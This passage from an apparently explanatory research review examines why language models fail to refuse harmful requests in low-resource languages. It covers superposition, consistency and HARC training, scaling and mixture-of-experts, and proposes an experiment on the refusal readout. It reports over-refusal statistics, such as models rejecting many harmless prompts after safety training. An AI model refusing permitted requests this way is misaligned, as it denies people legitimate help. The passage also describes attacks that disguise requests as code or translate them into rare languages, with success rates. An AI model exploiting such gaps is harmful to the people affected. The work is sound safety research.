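| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% |

The models kept the same number of dimensions, so a fixed shortage of dimensions can't explain most of the original failures. Languages outside the training data improved nearly as much as those in it, so not every language needed its own examples. Some still benefited from being included. Apertus's failure rate fell from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba, which was in the training data, but only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, which was not.

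Olmo's lower rate of harmful answers came with many more false refusals, so part of its improvement may come from general caution. The measured false refusal rates are probably higher than the true rates for all three models, because human raters judged only 65% of the supposedly harmless prompts to be harmless.

Before this training, harmful answers were not always most common in the rarest languages. Apertus gave harmful answers to 31.8% of requests in Amharic and 4.8% in French, but Olmo gave them to 5.8% in Amharic and 38.6% in Korean. After training, Olmo's rate in Amharic rose to 23.1%. Olmo may at first have written Amharic too poorly to give useful harmful answers and then improved, though Neuwinger and colleagues did not test this.

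To study rare features, the researchers also used the templates to replace generic words with the names of local groups, institutions and events, which are probably rarer in training text. The rest of the wording stayed the same. The local and generic versions caused failures about equally often, but fewer than half of the failures were on the same underlying requests, so the names affected which requests failed. The similar failure rates count against the simplest version of the interference hypothesis, although the researchers did not measure how often the names occurred in training.

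Refusal training in one group of languages can carry over to very different ones. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduces refusal training data in 12 European languages. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a Llama model trained on this data, it gave no harmful answers in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, where the original model had given them 4.3% of the time on average. They did not report how often the trained model refused harmless requests, so it may simply have become too cautious.

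### Making languages agree internally

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a second loss to ordinary safety training in English. This loss makes a model's representations of translations of the same request point in the same direction. It needs translated prompts but no replies in the other languages.

For each prompt, they take the activation vector at the end of each translation, apply a learned linear map and scale the result to length one. They put these vectors side by side in a matrix and calculate its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how much the vectors share common directions. The added loss is

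loss = −ln[exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

where τ controls how strongly the loss favours the largest value. If ten translations all have the same direction, σ₁ is √10, or about 3.16, and the others are zero. If the ten directions are all at right angles, every singular value is 1. The loss is lowest when the translations agree.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe replies to harmful Swahili requests was 6% before training, 7% after English safety training alone and 93% when the consistency loss was added. In Gemma-2-9B, the figures for Kurdish were 19%, 17% and 95%. In five languages outside the training data, Qwen's rate of harmful replies fell from 8.1% to 3.6% with English training alone and to 0.5% with the consistency loss added.

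Training in English alone therefore doesn't reliably carry over to rare languages. Consistency training on translated prompts may have helped by extending the model's coverage, strengthening its harm signal or removing interference from the language. Bu and colleagues measured how similar the translations' activations were, but they didn't measure how much other features disturbed the harm signal.

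Their main results also leave out false refusals. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test fell only from 55.2% to 52.7% for Qwen and rose from 49.3% to 54.6% for Gemma. The models therefore did not start refusing everything, but they could still have become too cautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Some of the improvement may come from clearer replies. Before training, Qwen gave safe replies to only 6% of Swahili requests on one test, but gave harmful replies to only 31% on another. The tests use different prompts and may also score garbled replies differently.

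### Connecting harm to refusal

If a model detects harm but the signal doesn't reliably trigger a refusal, strengthening that connection should help. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tested this with attacks in English. Their method adds a penalty whenever a harmful prompt's activations point too little along the harmfulness or refusal direction:

penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

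Each p is the cosine similarity between the activations and a direction, and m is the target. With a target of 0.3 and similarities of 0.4 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. For harmless prompts, the method penalises activations that point along either direction at all. It applies similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because the models often detected harm while writing the reply even when they had not detected it in the prompt.

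The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is useful because both methods used the same training examples. The table reports average success across four kinds of attack, along with false refusals on XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model and training | Successful attacks | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
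| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Coverage was the same for both methods, so it can't explain HARC's advantage. A better connection between harm and refusal probably explains some of it. But HARC also includes a term, absent from ordinary fine-tuning, that keeps the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. That term alone could account for much of the difference in false refusals.

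HARC helped least against an attack that disguises requests as computer code, the most unusual prompt format in the test. The attack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. The activations for these prompts were almost at right angles to both directions, so HARC had little signal to strengthen. The experiment does not show whether cross-talk cancelled the harm signal or the model never produced one.

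HARC also increased the overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions in the layers it trained. Overlap can therefore help safety when one feature is supposed to trigger the other. Chua and colleagues did not test low-resource languages, so they did not show whether this would repair refusals in Yoruba.

### Larger models

Interference should weaken as a model gets wider, which would fit the finding that language models' loss falls with width. In the refusal example, doubling the width would divide random cross-talk by √2 and cut missed refusals from 26% to 18%, if the number of active features stayed the same.

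Bu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, so we can compare two models from the same family. The 7B model has more than twice as many dimensions. The table gives each model's safety rates, averaged over five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones.

| Model | High-resource, original | Low-resource, original | Low-resource, English training | Low-resource, English training and consistency |
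|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 85% | 16% | 37% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91% | 16% | 30% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 25% | 35% | 94% |

The original gap between the two groups was about 69 percentage points in both the smallest and largest models. English safety training improved safety in low-resource languages by 22 points in the smallest model but only 10 in the largest. Bu and colleagues suggest small models share more of their internal space between languages, while larger models develop separate areas for each. If so, more space might reduce interference but also make safety training less likely to spread between languages. With consistency training, the smallest model nearly matched the largest, so its narrower activations did not prevent it from giving safe replies in these languages.

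Apertus shows a similar pattern. In one test, its 8B and 70B versions both gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the original English requests, but for translated requests the rate was 10.1% for the 8B model and 13.0% for the 70B model. The 70B model also made fewer false refusals, 5.3% against 10.2%. If we count every reply without harmful help as a refusal, the 70B model is only slightly better at telling harmful translated requests from harmless ones (d′ of 2.7 against 2.5) and differs mainly in having a higher threshold for refusing.

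Larger models do better in some other tests, but not equally across languages. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 models that process images fell from 54.8% at 3B to 38.2% at 7B. The Qwen models' safety improved more with size in high-resource languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) reports that larger models are better at classifying safety in African languages, but error rates still range from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja.

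A larger model can also be easier to attack because it is more capable. The code disguise worked on 35% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 69% of those to the 70B version. Where size does help, wider activations may not be the reason. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not consistently more robust without safety training, but needed fewer examples of attacks to learn to resist them. A larger model could therefore do better on rare inputs because it learns more from the few examples it has of them. A cleaner test would vary the width and keep the data, number of layers and safety training the same.

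### Separating features into experts

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compared toy versions of these models with ordinary networks, which use all their parameters on every input. Each model stored some of 100 features in 20 dimensions, which were either shared by the whole network or split between 4, 10 or 20 experts.

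Models with more experts had less superposition. Features in different experts did not interfere, although features in the same expert could. The ordinary network's reconstruction error was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower because superposition allowed it to store more features. Reducing interference this way can therefore leave out some features, possibly including a rare one needed for safety.

The toy results may not carry over to language models, where experts add their outputs to a shared activation vector. Features from different experts can interfere there even if they are separate inside the experts. The language models tested so far differ widely. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the large gap between English and Indian languages that Kompella and Mahajan measured. Another mixture-of-experts model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of translated requests in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests,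 but refused 32% of harmless ones. Without ordinary models trained on the same data for comparison, these results don't show whether using experts makes refusals more reliable on rare inputs.

Separating features may also have a disadvantage. In a middle layer of Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In the last layer, at most two were. They suggest this difference may cause the safety gap. If different experts produce refusals in different languages, safety training in English may not change the experts used for Tamil.

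### An experiment on the refusal readout

The feature-angle column is empty for refusal. Lu and colleagues found that wrong answers to factual questions varied with feature angles within a language, but they did not test refusals. The tokenisation row is also empty, because none of these studies changed how a request was split into tokens while keeping its language and meaning fixed. The wider-model column has only rough evidence, because the larger models differed in more than width.

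An experiment on the refusal readout could provide the most direct evidence:

1. Choose harmful and harmless requests that differ by only a few words, in a model with public training data. Match them for language, frequency in training, number of tokens and translation quality, and keep only requests that the model demonstrably understands.
2. Find the direction that a later layer uses to detect harm, and check that changing the activations along it changes refusals.
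3. Measure each request's signal and cross-talk along that direction, then test whether the cross-talk predicts which requests the model fails to refuse.
4. Remove the cross-talk and see whether the refusals return.
5. Repeat the test with a stronger harm signal instead.

If r is the readout direction and C is the measured cross-talk on a request, the removal is

x′ = x − C·r/|r|²

This changes the reading by exactly −C. The researchers would have to decide in advance which features count as cross-talk, because a feature for poison can be evidence of harm, while one for Yoruba or bullet points should not affect the reading. They would also need to intervene before error correction rounds a weak reading to zero.

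Removing cross-talk and strengthening the signal both move the activations along r. If cross-talk has lowered a reading by 0.3, removing it has the same effect as adding 0.3 to the signal. So if either change restores refusal on a single request, we can't tell whether cross-talk or a weak signal caused the failure. Testing many requests can separate the two explanations, because cross-talk varies between requests, raising some readings and lowering others.

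A useful control therefore swaps the corrections, so that each request gets the amount calculated for another. If interference is the cause, the interventions should have these effects in the example with a weak signal and doubled cross-talk.

| Intervention | Missed refusals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 5.5% |
| Remove each request's own cross-talk | 0% | 0% |
| Remove an amount measured on another request | 33% | 13% |
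| Raise the harm signal from 0.7 to 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Add 0.3 to every reading | 5.5% | 26% |

If the measured cross-talk does not affect refusals, the correct amounts should work no better than the swapped ones. If strengthening the signal works but removing the cross-talk does not, a weak signal is the better explanation.

Researchers have already carried out parts of this design. Kompella and Mahajan restored most missed refusals by strengthening the harm signal, but they did not measure or remove cross-talk. In the TaxiGPT experiment, removing noise reduced errors, but the model was not one that refuses requests.

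Measuring the cross-talk is probably the hardest part, because sparse autoencoders often miss rare features. If they captured only half of the cross-talk's variance, removing that half would cut missed refusals from 26% to 18% and false refusals from 5.5% to 1.2%. A partial recovery would therefore still be evidence of interference, but no recovery could mean the autoencoder had missed the features responsible.
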